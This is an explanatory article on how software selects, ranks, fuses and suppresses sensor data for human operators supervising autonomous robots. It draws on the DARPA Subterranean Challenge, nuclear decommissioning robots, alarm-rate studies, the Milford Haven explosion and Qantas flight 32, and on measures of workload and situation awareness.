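# Selecting information for human operators who supervise autonomous robots

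## What does a person who supervises robots see and do?

The operator of a robot in a mine, a reactor building or the air above a city works out of sight of it and relies entirely on the video, maps, sensor readings and alarms it sends back. One robot can send more than a person can comfortably follow, and one operator often supervises several. Software therefore combines readings, ranks them or leaves some off the screen. Deciding what the operator will see is a problem in human factors, the branch of engineering that studies how people and machines work together.

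### From steering to supervising

Ways of controlling robots differ in how much the robot does by itself. In teleoperation, the operator steers a robot from a distance, using its sensors. In supervisory control, the operator sets goals, watches the robot act by itself, and steps in when needed. A fully autonomous robot does its job with nobody watching or approving. In *Telerobotics* (1995), the National Research Council placed all of these on a continuum of human involvement and argued that people were still needed because robots were not capable enough to manage alone in unstructured places. Thirty years later, robots do much more alone, and the operator's work has changed as a result.

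Steering a complex robot takes the operator's head and both hands. In *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (Lin, Chen and Huang, 2026), operators wear a virtual-reality headset that shows video from a camera in the robot's head. They turn the robot's head by turning their own, move its arms by moving two hand-held controllers, and use touchpads on the controllers to raise its torso and drive its base. A laser scanner on the base also measures distances, but the operator sees these only as a small map of nearby obstacles, which turns red when the robot comes within 10 centimetres of one.

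Operators at nuclear sites have also steered robots directly. *MIRRAX* (2022) describes a job in March 2018 at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, where an operator manually drove a tethered robot through a low-level radioactive facility. The operator steered using a camera picture and stopped the robot every so often so that a laser scanner could turn and collect more points for a map.

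In the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for hidden objects such as backpacks and phones. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots during a run. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how that person's job changed. In an early round, the winning team's supervisor told each robot where to go and how to get there. By the final, the supervisor gave orders such as "explore", "stay inside this box on the map" or "come home", and the robots found their own way. The supervisor followed their positions on a shared map, judged the finds they reported, and called up pictures from a robot when something needed a closer look. The supervisor could also give a robot a time budget to explore beyond radio range, where it was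 effectively fully autonomous until it came back.

*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) distinguishes two working patterns among people who monitor robots remotely outside competitions. Some watch camera feeds continuously for long stretches. Others manage by exception, turning to a robot when it raises an alert. The second pattern also appeared in *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), in which six experienced pilots supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings. One pilot described taking manual control only when the autopilot could not resolve a problem, such as a lost GPS position. An operator who works this way learns of trouble only from the display, so it matters how data gets there.

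### From the sensor to the screen

Team CERBERUS documented its system in enough detail that a reader can trace a single measurement through it. One example is carbon dioxide, which marked one kind of artifact. The robots detected it with a dedicated gas sensor.

The sensor outputs a concentration, which is raw data because nobody has yet combined, interpreted or ranked it. Software on the robot rescales the value to a standard range and checks it against a threshold. A value above the threshold starts a cluster, and the software adds further readings that the robot took close by. Lower values don't start a cluster, so the operator never learns of them. Once a cluster holds enough high readings, the robot reports its centre, which reduces a series of measurements to one point on a map.

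The report then has to cross a radio link, which is poor underground. The team treated artifact reports, maps, telemetry and the "heartbeat" (a regular signal that the robot is still running) as essential data, which every robot could send all the time. It treated camera streams as non-essential, and only the robot that the supervisor had selected could send them, in reduced form. The rule saved bandwidth, and the team also wanted it because it helped the supervisor concentrate on one robot at a time.

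At the control station, software merges the robots' maps and recalculates the position of each find as the merged map improves. A sound then alerts the supervisor, the find appears in a side panel, and the supervisor accepts, corrects or rejects it. An accepted find becomes a marker on the map.

Data can drop out at the robot's threshold or at the radio, and it loses detail in the cluster and the merged map. The operator can undo only some of these losses, and could do so by asking a robot for its video or a finer laser scan. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* lists maps and laser scans among the data available on request, but does not list raw gas values.

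Designers also select information when they lay out the screen. In *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022) describe the display they designed for another team in the contest, CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The team's supervisor usually had four to six robots, each with more than 30 sensors and status indicators. The designers had to decide which of these to show at all times, which to put in a secondary view, which to combine and which to prioritize.

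### Four robots in a nuclear building

In a hypothetical case, one operator sits in a control room outside a contaminated nuclear building while four robots inside map the rooms and measure radiation. Each robot drives itself, but the operator can change its route, stop it or take over the steering. Each sends video, a laser map, radiation readings and data on its condition, such as battery charge, motor temperature and radio signal.

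Real projects come close to this. *The Ballad of the Bots* (2024) presents a use case developed with Sellafield Ltd, in which teams of robots map a nuclear environment before decommissioning. The safety case, the documented argument that the work is safe, requires human oversight. In *Radiation Surveys in Active Nuclear Facilities with Heterogeneous Collaborative Mobile Robots* (2024), Meza, Horan and Macris chose a team of different robots to survey for alpha, beta and gamma contamination because they considered one all-purpose robot impractical. *ASAP-MO* (2025) describes steering such a mixed fleet by hand as "beyond human capabilities", which is a good reason to let the four robots drive themselves.

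Four robots with four kinds of data produce 16 streams if each kind counts as one stream. The number is far higher if each camera view, radiation reading and status indicator counts separately. For example, each robot might have three camera views, as in the two-robot display that Zhou and colleagues built, separate readings for alpha, beta and gamma radiation, and 30 health and status indicators, slightly fewer than Kaufmann and colleagues had to accommodate.

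| Data | Per robot | Four robots |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 3 | 12 |
| Laser map | 1 | 4 |
| Radiation readings | 3 | 12 |
| Health and status | 30 | 120 |
| Total | 37 | 148 |

If the operator spent one second on each item, checking them all would take almost two and a half minutes and leave no time to act on any of them. This estimate is rough, because a battery level takes less than a second to read and video of a dark corridor takes much longer.

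A display that shows everything can overwhelm the operator, who may miss the one reading that matters among 147 others. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), from another team in DARPA's contest, reports that the supervisor's workload "increased substantially" as the fleet grew. But a display that shows only a selection reflects what its designers expected to matter, so it can hide a reading the operator needs. If the gamma reading on the third robot rises but stays just below the alert threshold, for example, the operator sees nothing unusual on the screen and has no reason to investigate.

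### Workload and situation awareness

To study this trade-off, researchers need to know how hard the operator is working and how much the operator understands. Workload is how much of an operator's mental capacity the work takes up. Overload occurs when the work demands more than the operator can process in the time available, so performance falls.

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. The standard account, which Mica Endsley published in 1995, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. In the nuclear building, the operator perceives that the third robot's gamma reading is rising, understands that the sensor is working and the robot has driven into contamination, and anticipates that the wheels will carry the contamination into the next room unless the robot stops. An operator who sees the reading rise but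 blames the sensor has succeeded at the first level and failed at the second.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 earlier reviews and notes that the field has no universally accepted working definition of situation awareness. One critic it quotes calls the concept "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". All 14 reviews nevertheless refer to Endsley's three levels, and most of the tests use them.

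### How researchers measure them

Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s (*Synthetic TLX*, 2026). *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024) identifies it as the predominant workload measure in robot teleoperation. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The original version weights the scales before averaging them, but *Bringing usability testing to the front lines* reports that a simpler "raw" version without weights has become much more common. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviewed 19 studies that used a computer test in which people do several cockpit-like tasks at once. The average NASA-TLX score was about 25 for easy versions of the test and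 about 63 for hard versions.

The questionnaire's main weakness is that people normally fill it in after the task. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* cautions that such a rating can reflect fatigue and frustration as well as the demands of the task, and can miss changes from one stage to the next. An hour in the nuclear building might get a moderate score even if it included three frantic minutes, when the operator would be most likely to miss an alarm.

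A secondary task can measure an operator's workload in real time. For example, the operator might press a button at every tone while supervising the robots. Slow or missed presses suggest that supervision leaves little spare capacity. However, responding to the tones adds to the workload. Operators also choose which task to neglect, so steady button-pressing may hide careless supervision.

The easiest way to measure situation awareness is again to ask people to rate their own. The best-known form is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which asks how much attention the situation demanded, how much the person could supply, and how well the person understood the situation. The first two are close to workload. A more serious problem is that people do not know what they missed. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between SART and tests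 of what people knew. Ratings also depend on the outcome, as people whose mission went well tend to report good awareness whether or not they had it.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests knowledge directly. The experimenter freezes a simulation, hides the display and asks questions that have right answers. Xu and colleagues asked their drone pilots which buildings had drones working on them (perception), why each stopped drone had stopped (understanding), and how many more would probably stop within the next minute (anticipation). SAGAT has the best record of the available measures. According to Moens and colleagues, it detected an expected difference between conditions 85.5 per cent of the time across 152 studies, and 94 per cent of the time in the 64 studies that applied it as intended.

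SAGAT results still depend on the questions asked. As the fleet in the drone study grew from five to fifteen, the pilots' average score on drone status fell from 0.86 to 0.61, and their SART ratings fell too. Yet their score for knowing which buildings had active drones rose from 0.65 to 0.80. They may have become more aware of this, but more likely "all of them" was often a good guess with fifteen drones and five buildings. Six pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right. SAGAT also cannot show that an operator missed something the experimenter did not ask about, which is a problem when a study concerns information that a display left out.

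No one can freeze a real robot fleet or, as *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out, real traffic. An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), asks the operator one question at a time while the work continues and the display stays visible, and records how quickly the operator answers. SPAM detected expected differences in 64 per cent of cases, less often than SAGAT. In six of 15 studies, the questions harmed performance or raised workload.

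Physiological sensors can measure an operator's awareness without the need for questions. Eye trackers record where the operator looks, scalp electrodes record brain activity (EEG), and other sensors record heart activity. All of these run continuously, but they measure awareness indirectly. Heart rate and eye movements respond to workload as well as awareness, and changing light also makes eye tracking less reliable. Eye tracking measures only perception, since it can show that the operator looked at the gamma reading but not whether they took it in. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation. EEG may also measure understanding and anticipation. In all three EEG studies that Moens and colleagues found, the results agreed with question-based scores, which is encouraging but very limited evidence.

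## When does more information make operators perform worse?

The best figures on how much information one person can handle come from refineries and pipelines. Operators there supervise equipment from a control room and respond to alarms, a job similar to watching four robots in a nuclear building. Researchers can easily count the alarms and time each response.

### How many alarms can one operator handle?

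In older control rooms, every alarm needed its own light and wiring on a wall panel, so engineers limited how many they installed. Once computers replaced the panels, engineers could add an alarm by typing in a value, and plants accumulated far more of them. When something went wrong, operators could face an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them.

Industry bodies responded with limits on alarm rates. In Britain, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published the guide EEMUA 191 in 1999. The International Society of Automation (ISA) followed in 2009 with the standard ISA-18.2, which the international standard IEC 62682 later extended. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the main limits, all in alarms per ten minutes.

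| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too demanding | 1 to 2 |
| After an upset | Fewer than 10 is manageable, more than 20 is hard to cope with | Fewer than 10 in any ten minutes |

David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, explained in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA's limits came mostly from consensus estimates rather than experiments, and that ISA essentially reused them. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators, control-system vendors and academics to which Strobhar belongs, commissioned two experiments from Louisiana State University to test the limits.

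In the first experiment, more than 30 students ran a simulated pipeline while alarms arrived at 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 per ten minutes. The researchers timed how long the students took to acknowledge each alarm and start correcting the fault, and checked whether they responded correctly. Performance was almost the same at every rate up to 10, and fell significantly at 20. How far it fell depended on the display. One version listed the alarms in order of arrival and marked their priority by colour, while the other grouped them by priority. At 20 alarms per ten minutes, students with the grouped list performed about 40 per cent better than those with the list in order of arrival.

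The second experiment used professional refinery operators and pipeline controllers and lasted 60 minutes instead of ten. It tested 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes, going up to higher rates than the first experiment. The mix of alarms was also more realistic, with only 5 per cent high priority and 80 per cent low, whereas the students had received equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-priority alarms. The professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, a queue began to form.

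The queue grows because alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. Thirty alarms in ten minutes is one every 20 seconds. An operator who spends 26 seconds on each can handle about 23 of them, so seven are still waiting after ten minutes and 14 after twenty. At 15 alarms per ten minutes, the operator has 40 seconds for each and needs only 19. The professionals became slower as the rate rose because they had to spend more time assessing new alarms. They kept up with the high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones, which is sensible as long as the priorities are right.

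When the professionals repeated part of the students' test, they did about as well as the students at 10 alarms per ten minutes but were twice as fast at 20. The grouped list helped them less than it helped the students, although 80 per cent of them preferred it. This may be because they had more experience, or because even at the highest rate they faced only one or two high-priority alarms in ten minutes, few enough to find easily in a list ordered by arrival.

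Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who ran the experiments, conclude that the published limits are conservative. That is probably true of someone who only answers alarms, as the participants did. Real operators also adjust the plant, talk to colleagues and keep records, so 30 alarms per ten minutes is better treated as a ceiling than as a target. The experiments also timed responses to individual alarms, so they do not show whether an operator would recognise that twenty alarms had the same cause. Chemical Processing cites survey figures showing that real plants do exceed 30 alarms per ten minutes, with an average monthly peak of 31 to 50 at 95 per cent of consoles.

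### Two emergencies

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated, and its guidance sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000) reports that the two control room operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is an average of one every 2.4 seconds, more than eight times the highest rate in the experiment with professionals.

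HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* confirms that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists problems that fewer alarms would not have solved. The control-room screens gave no overview of the process, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, so the operators lacked the two pieces of information they most needed. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, which kept the alarms coming.

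One remedy is to rank the messages so that the operator deals with the worst first. The pilots of Qantas flight 32 had a system that did this. On 4 November 2010, their Airbus A380 was climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board when a turbine disc in one engine burst. Fragments damaged the wing and the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and flight-control systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) reconstructs what the pilots saw.

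The aircraft's monitoring system shows each fault with a procedure for dealing with it. It sorts faults into three levels of severity and puts the most important first. If a more serious fault appears, its procedure interrupts the one in progress. When there are many faults, the pilots can't see the less important ones at the end of the list until they have worked through those above.

The pilots told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes to get through the messages, but they needed about 50. The captain later said there were more than 120 checklists, according to Flight Safety Australia. Resetting the fuel computer brought back some procedures that the pilots had already completed. The pilots took so much care over the fuel faults that the fuel page once stayed on the screen for eight minutes. Other messages concerned a hydraulic system on the undamaged side of the aircraft,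 which made the pilots wonder whether the monitoring system itself had failed. They called up the engine and hydraulic pages, discussed what they saw and decided to trust it. Airbus later confirmed that all the messages were valid.

Meanwhile, people outside the cockpit had trouble getting information to the pilots. Cabin crew who had seen fuel escaping from the wing called the captain but got no answer. The airline sent a message saying it had received multiple failure reports from the aircraft, and the pilots had time only to acknowledge it. One pilot eventually walked into the cabin to look at the damage.

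The pilots nevertheless landed safely, and the ATSB judged that they had worked as a competent team. They coped largely because they had time. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they flew a holding pattern until they had finished the list. There were also five pilots in the cockpit, three more than the aircraft needs. The ATSB thought that two pilots would probably have responded in much the same way, but might have stayed in the air longer. With an uncontrolled fire on board, the same list could have been fatal. Ranking put the messages in a good order, but it did not reduce their number or show the pilots what the faults together meant for the aircraft.

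### Overload with very little data

Robot operators can struggle even with far less information than this. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise at KHG, the organisation that German nuclear companies set up to use robots in responding to accidents. The researchers took part as trainee operators. In the main mission, the operator drove a robot to a mock-up of a contaminated room and opened the door with a wire loop on the robot's arm. The operator then had to find an object the size of an AA battery and place it in a shielded container.

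Three trainees attempted the mission and took 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed guidance from a colleague standing near the robot. As they tired, they made many unnecessary movements. Chiou and colleagues concluded that the demands on the operator's thinking and attention impeded performance the most.

Those demands did not come from abundant data. The operator watched video from the robot's four cameras on a ten-inch screen. The views were narrow, and the lighting and picture quality varied. The operator had to work out from this video where the arm was in relation to the door or the container, while also controlling every movement by hand. KHG's standard practice is to add information by having a second robot, with its own operator, follow the first and film it from outside. The exercise included no run without this second view, so it does not show how much the view helped. The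 researchers also relied on notes, informal conversations and their own experience instead of formal measurements. Even so, removing a camera probably would not have made the job easier.

### Using touch and hearing

Nearly everything on an operator's display competes for visual attention, so one proposal is to deliver some of the information through another sense. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* with 18 people who monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone through four camera feeds. In each trial, up to three other vehicles approached the monitored vehicle almost simultaneously, and the participant reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

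Participants did this with the screens alone, with a vibrating vest alone and with both. The vest had 40 small motors and gave a one-second buzz for each approaching vehicle, at a point on the body that matched the vehicle's direction. After each trial, participants rated their awareness on SART and their workload on the NASA-TLX. The average scores were:

| | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
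|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.28 | 15.98 | 4.74 | 5.44 |
| Vest only | 23.69 | 21.52 | 4.64 | 5.53 |
| Screens and vest | 25.45 | 21.52 | 4.81 | 5.79 |

Both conditions with the vest produced significantly higher awareness ratings than the screens alone, and workload did not change significantly. The extra information therefore seems to have helped without adding much workload. The workload result is less certain, because the experiment had only a 39 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The awareness scores are also only self-ratings.

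Besides moving information from the eyes to the skin, the vest spared participants the work of finding approaching vehicles. With the screens alone, they had to search four camera feeds, whereas the vest signaled where the vehicles were using the simulator's own data. This may be why people rated their awareness higher with the vest and no picture than with the screens alone. With a real robot, the vest's signals would be only as reliable as the robot's hazard detection.

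Participants reported significantly higher workload with the drone than with the car, although both had four camera feeds and at most three approaching vehicles. Cars could approach from eight positions at ground level, and drones from 14 positions at three heights. Since there was no more video to watch, the extra work seems to have come from piecing together a more complicated space.

*Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* (Han, Norton and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea behind such displays more directly. Multiple Resource Theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed, predicts that two tasks interfere less if they use different senses. Eleven people, eight of them first responders, steered a robot through rooms and hallways in search of four hidden threats. A simulated sensor indicated the nearest threat with either a line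 on the screen or a ping in the headphones. At the same time, participants had to memorise and repeat sequences of five directions, which they either read or heard.

According to Wickens's theory, people should have done best when one task used the eyes and the other the ears. But workload, search time, threats found and collisions did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence against the theory because eleven people are too few to reveal a modest effect, and most found all four threats whichever display they had, which left little room for improvement. The theory also distinguishes spatial from verbal information. Because the search was spatial and the memory task verbal, the two may not have competed much even when both used the same sense.

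Other experiments suggest that the choice of sense matters most for short alerts. Han and colleagues cite research in which people reacted fastest to sounds and slowest to visual signals, but also a study in which combining sight, sound and touch made performance worse. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which touch cues improved performance, especially when workload was high. A buzz or a tone is therefore a good way to make a busy operator look at a particular robot. Spreading information across the senses has not been proven to reduce workload over a whole mission.

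### Explanations that cost little

Adding text to a screen can also be harmless if it answers a question the operator already has. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants managed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a first and a second choice of plan, and its first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions. The researchers varied how much the software disclosed about its reasoning and uncertainty. With more disclosure, participants made better decisions, and neither their workload nor their response times increased.

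Participants had to accept or reject a plan, so they needed to know the reasons for it. Without an explanation, they would have had to reconstruct those reasons or guess. They also dealt with only one mission at a time, so the result does not show that an operator could read similar explanations from four robots during an emergency.

### Too little to do

An almost empty display can also make operators perform worse, because people are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. Wang and colleagues note that long periods of routine monitoring cause disengagement in operators, who must then give a rare hazard their full attention immediately. Their trials were too short to test this, since the hazard appeared about ten seconds after the start.

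The problem is most serious for operators who manage by exception. After two quiet hours, the operator of the nuclear robots may have a very low workload and only a vague idea of where each robot is. When an alert comes, the operator must catch up on the situation before deciding what to do, and has no more time than an operator who had been following all along.

### What causes overload?

The rate at which information arrives has the best evidence as a cause of worse performance. Its effect depends on whether new alarms or messages arrive faster than the operator can deal with them, and on how long they can safely wait, so a count alone says little. In the nuclear building, a hundred readings that stay normal may need very little attention, whereas an alert every 20 seconds could occupy the operator completely.

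Clutter also affects performance. The students' results with the grouped alarm list are the clearest evidence, because the researchers changed the arrangement and kept the alarms the same. The smaller benefit for professionals suggests that good arrangement helps most when many urgent items need attention at once.

The effort of combining sources is probably just as important, although no experiment described here isolates it. It would explain why trainees with four cameras struggled, why drones were harder to monitor than cars, and why a correctly ranked list took experienced pilots 50 minutes. Competition for one sense is the least supported cause of lasting overload.

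Deleting data is therefore only one way for the designer of the four-robot display to reduce the operator's load, and often not the best. If the operator has to compare three gamma readings with a map to find the source of contamination, plotting all three on the map makes the task easier without removing any information, while hiding one makes it harder.

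## What can a machine do to sensor data before the operator sees it?

Software can plot sensor readings on a map, hide a reading, or change the data in other ways. These methods differ in how much of the original data stays on the screen and in whether the operator can recover the rest.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the usual way to divide up the work a machine can take over from a person. The four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the nuclear building, a robot might point its own sensors and sort the readings (acquisition), work out that its battery will run flat before it gets back (analysis), recommend turning round (decision) and drive itself to the door (action). A cautious designer could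 automate the first two stages heavily and leave the decision to the operator.

In the model's acquisition stage, operations differ in what they do to the raw data. Sorting items into a priority list or highlighting some of them keeps the raw data visible. Filtering may hide some of it, because the machine brings only selected items to the operator's attention. Combining several readings into one value belongs to the analysis stage and can also hide the original readings.

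The table lists the main operations, starting with those that leave most in view.

| Operation | Example in the nuclear building | Where the original data is |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | One list of alerts from all four robots, most urgent first | On the screen, perhaps far down |
| Highlighting | A robot with a rising gamma reading turns orange on the map | On the screen |
| Fusing | Four laser maps and 12 radiation readings become one coloured map | Behind the map, if the system stores it |
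| Reducing to an indicator | One score from 0 to 1 for each robot's surroundings | Behind the score, if the system stores it |
| Suppression | Normal battery levels move to a secondary page | On the other page |
| Filtering | Software deletes repeated temperature alerts | Gone |
| On-board selection | A robot sends video only when it detects something | On the robot, until it overwrites the data or breaks down |

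### Ranking and highlighting

Ranking software gives every item a priority and sorts the list by it. Highlighting usually leaves an item in its place and changes its colour. In *The Use of Simulation in the Development of Human Factors Guidelines*, a 1990s paper for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues use the term "dynamic prioritization" for displays in which unimportant alarms stay on the screen but look different from important ones.

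Highlighting leaves every item on the display, so the operator has nothing to recover but still has to look past the unimportant items. If the four-robot display turns five of its 148 items red, the other 143 can still distract the operator.

A list sorted by urgency also loses the order of events, which often points to the cause. Suppose the second robot's radio signal weakens, its map stops updating, and it then reports that it has lost its position. The list puts the lost position at the top and the weak signal that explains it near the bottom. In their experiment, O'Hara and colleagues gave operators a second list, sorted by time, with every version of the main display.

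### Fusing readings into one map

A gamma reading means little to an operator who doesn't know where the robot took it. *A Taxonomy of Semantic Information in Robot-Assisted Disaster Response* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about radiation and describes several levels of information, with raw data at the bottom. Software turns raw data into things a person would recognise at a glance, such as a victim or a cracked wall, and then into judgements, such as how dangerous a place is or how hard it is to cross. Each higher level leaves the operator less to interpret but omits some of the information in the level below.

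Software can build a radiation map by stamping each reading with a time and a position, dividing the floor into cells and giving each cell one value. Averaging the readings in a cell can make a small hot spot look like mild contamination. For example, readings of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0 microsieverts per hour average 0.9. Using the highest reading preserves the hot spot, but it also preserves any false spike from a faulty sensor. The operator can tell a hot spot from a false spike only if the system keeps the individual readings and lets the operator see them.

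The Symbiotic Multi-Robot Fleet fuses data from several robots. *Lessons learned* (Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues, 2023) describes its demonstration at RAICo1, a test building in Cumbria that imitates the obstacles at Sellafield. The operator worked through a digital twin, a three-dimensional computer model of the building linked to the robots inside. Two wheeled robots first scanned the rooms with lasers. Software merged their scans into one map of small cubes and laid it over the building plans, so anything new or out of place stood out.

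A small drone then flew in, and its video showed a puddle beside a waste drum. The team marked the spot in the model with a hazard tag. Another robot drove up with radar and radiation detectors to identify the puddle. It was Epsom salts in water, a harmless stand-in for radioactive liquid, and the radar could tell it from plain water and from dry concrete. Finally, a four-legged robot fetched a gamma sensor and held it at heights 5.5 centimetres apart, up to about 1.2 metres. The twin displays such a scan as a stack of discs, which are larger and redder where the dose is higher.

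The discs come in ten sizes and colours, so two readings within the same band look identical. A hazard tag simplifies more, because it replaces a stretch of video with one symbol. The operator can recover much of the lost detail by moving through the model to the tag, and anyone can replay the mission afterwards.

Mitchell and colleagues write that the tags minimised overload, but they did not measure workload, and they acknowledge that they had less data to display than the teams in DARPA's contest. The gamma doses in the disc display were simulated. Because of wireless problems, the team fed the data into the twin after the mission, so the demonstration was a weak test of how well the display would serve an operator who has to react at once. RAICo has since developed a digital twin that instead corrects the operator's commands on their way to the robot, for example by stopping an arm that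 is about to hit a wall (Salivio, *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work*, 2026).

### Maps of what a robot can do

A map can also leave out most of the geometry and keep what the robot could do at each place. Meijer, Kemmeren and colleagues (2024), in *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders*, built such a display with the Dutch police, who want robots to look inside illegal drug laboratories before people go in. The software adds a point to the graph whenever the robot walks more than two metres from the nearest existing point. Each point stores a small map of the floor around it and a list of the objects there.

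Lines in the graph stand for actions, and rules the designers wrote in advance determine which actions the robot can take in each place. It can explore where open floor leads somewhere unknown, and it can open closed doors. If it detects a person or a container, it asks the operator to take over.

The operator sees visited places as red points, unexplored openings as green ones and objects as blue ones, and can click on a point to give the robot a new job. This is much quicker to take in than video, but the software can only mark the kinds of object it can recognise. Its object detector was limited to the categories in COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs with categories for everyday objects such as bottles and chairs but none for chemical drums. The software could also read printed markers, but real drug laboratories do not have them.

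An unfamiliar hazard might therefore never become a blue point. The operator could still see it in the robot's live video, which the screen shows beside the graph, but nothing on the graph would prompt them to look. In the nuclear building, a graph like this would help the operator decide where to send each robot next, but it would not show a slow rise in gamma radiation unless a designer had written a rule for it.

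### Reducing a scene to one number

A machine can condense sensor data even further, into an indicator. *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a robot's sensors to compute four scores, each between 0 and 1, for laser noise, risk to the robot, signs of human activity and radiation. The system combines these into an overall score, Situational Semantics Richness, which alerts the operator to a scene that deserves attention.

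The radiation score shows how such a conversion can lose information. Its formula is 1/(1 + e^(8 − 8G)), where G is the dose rate in microsieverts per hour. The curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so ordinary background radiation scores close to 0. A dose rate of 0.5 scores 0.02, 1 scores 0.5 and 1.5 scores 0.98. Anything above 2 scores practically 1, although the robot's detector measures up to 100. An operator who sees only the score knows that there is radiation but cannot tell a reading of 3 from a reading of 90.

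Combining the four scores into an overall score hides more information. The software gives high scores extra weight, adds all four and compresses the total into the range from 0 to 1. If laser noise is at 0.9, radiation rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the other two scores are zero, the total rises by about 13 per cent before compression and hardly at all after it. Tests with a real robot confirmed that weak signals barely changed the overall score while a stronger one was present. The overall score is also averaged over the last five seconds, which smooths out both false detections and brief real ones.

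An indicator can fall even when nothing has become safer. In one run, the robot turned to face a black curtain, a hazard sign left its camera's view, and the score dropped until the sign was visible again. The operator can check the four separate scores to find out what raised or lowered the total. Those scores don't show how far a reading lies beyond the top of its curve, so the display has to show the reading itself if the operator needs to know that.

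There is some evidence that operators like such scores. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues analysed results from 14 people who searched a mock disaster site for two victims while solving puzzles about rotated shapes. Each person did this once with scores for human activity, radiation and laser noise on the screen, and once without. With the scores, people gave lower workload ratings on the NASA-TLX and were quicker to change the robot's driving mode when the situation changed, but they did not find significantly more victims.

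These benefits are uncertain. A warning sound accompanied each rising score, so the sound alone may explain the faster reactions. The researchers also compared 12 outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, which they justified by calling the study exploratory. None of the differences would remain significant under the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests.

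### Suppression and the two kinds of alarm processing

Suppression takes an item off the main display but lets the operator call it up. In the nuclear building, the 120 health and status readings could move to a secondary page while they stay normal, leaving 28 items on the main display. Calling up a suppressed item takes time, and the operator needs a reason to look. O'Hara and colleagues describe a trade-off between removing distractions and adding the work of retrieving suppressed alarms.

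Control-room software uses two main methods to decide which alarms an operator doesn't need. One, nuisance alarm processing, removes alarms that are irrelevant to what the plant is doing at the time. For example, a pipe that is out of service for maintenance is cold, so its low-temperature alarm is not useful to the operator. Similarly, software could safely drop the stationary-robot alert for a robot on its charging dock. This works only if the record of what each machine is doing is correct. If the record lists a robot as docked when it has stopped in a corridor, the software drops an alert that the operator needs.

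Redundant alarm processing removes alarms that another alarm already implies. When a pump stops, flow and pressure fall as well, so one fault sets off three alarms. Software that contains these causal links shows the pump alarm and removes the other two. The operator sees the cause without having to work it out from the symptoms.

But O'Hara and colleagues warn that removing the symptom alarms can deprive operators of confirmation that the remaining alarm is true. A pump alarm may mean that the pump has stopped, or that a sensor on a healthy pump has failed. Alarms for low flow and low pressure would confirm that the pump had stopped, because a failed sensor would not affect the flow or pressure. An experienced operator who saw a pump alarm on its own would suspect the sensor, but can't draw that inference if the software always hides the other alarms.

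The causal links can also be wrong in a particular case. If the third robot reports a jammed wheel, the software hides the temperature alert, because a jammed wheel normally makes the motor hot. But if an electrical fault is heating the motor, the operator sees only the wheel problem and may tell the robot to push harder.

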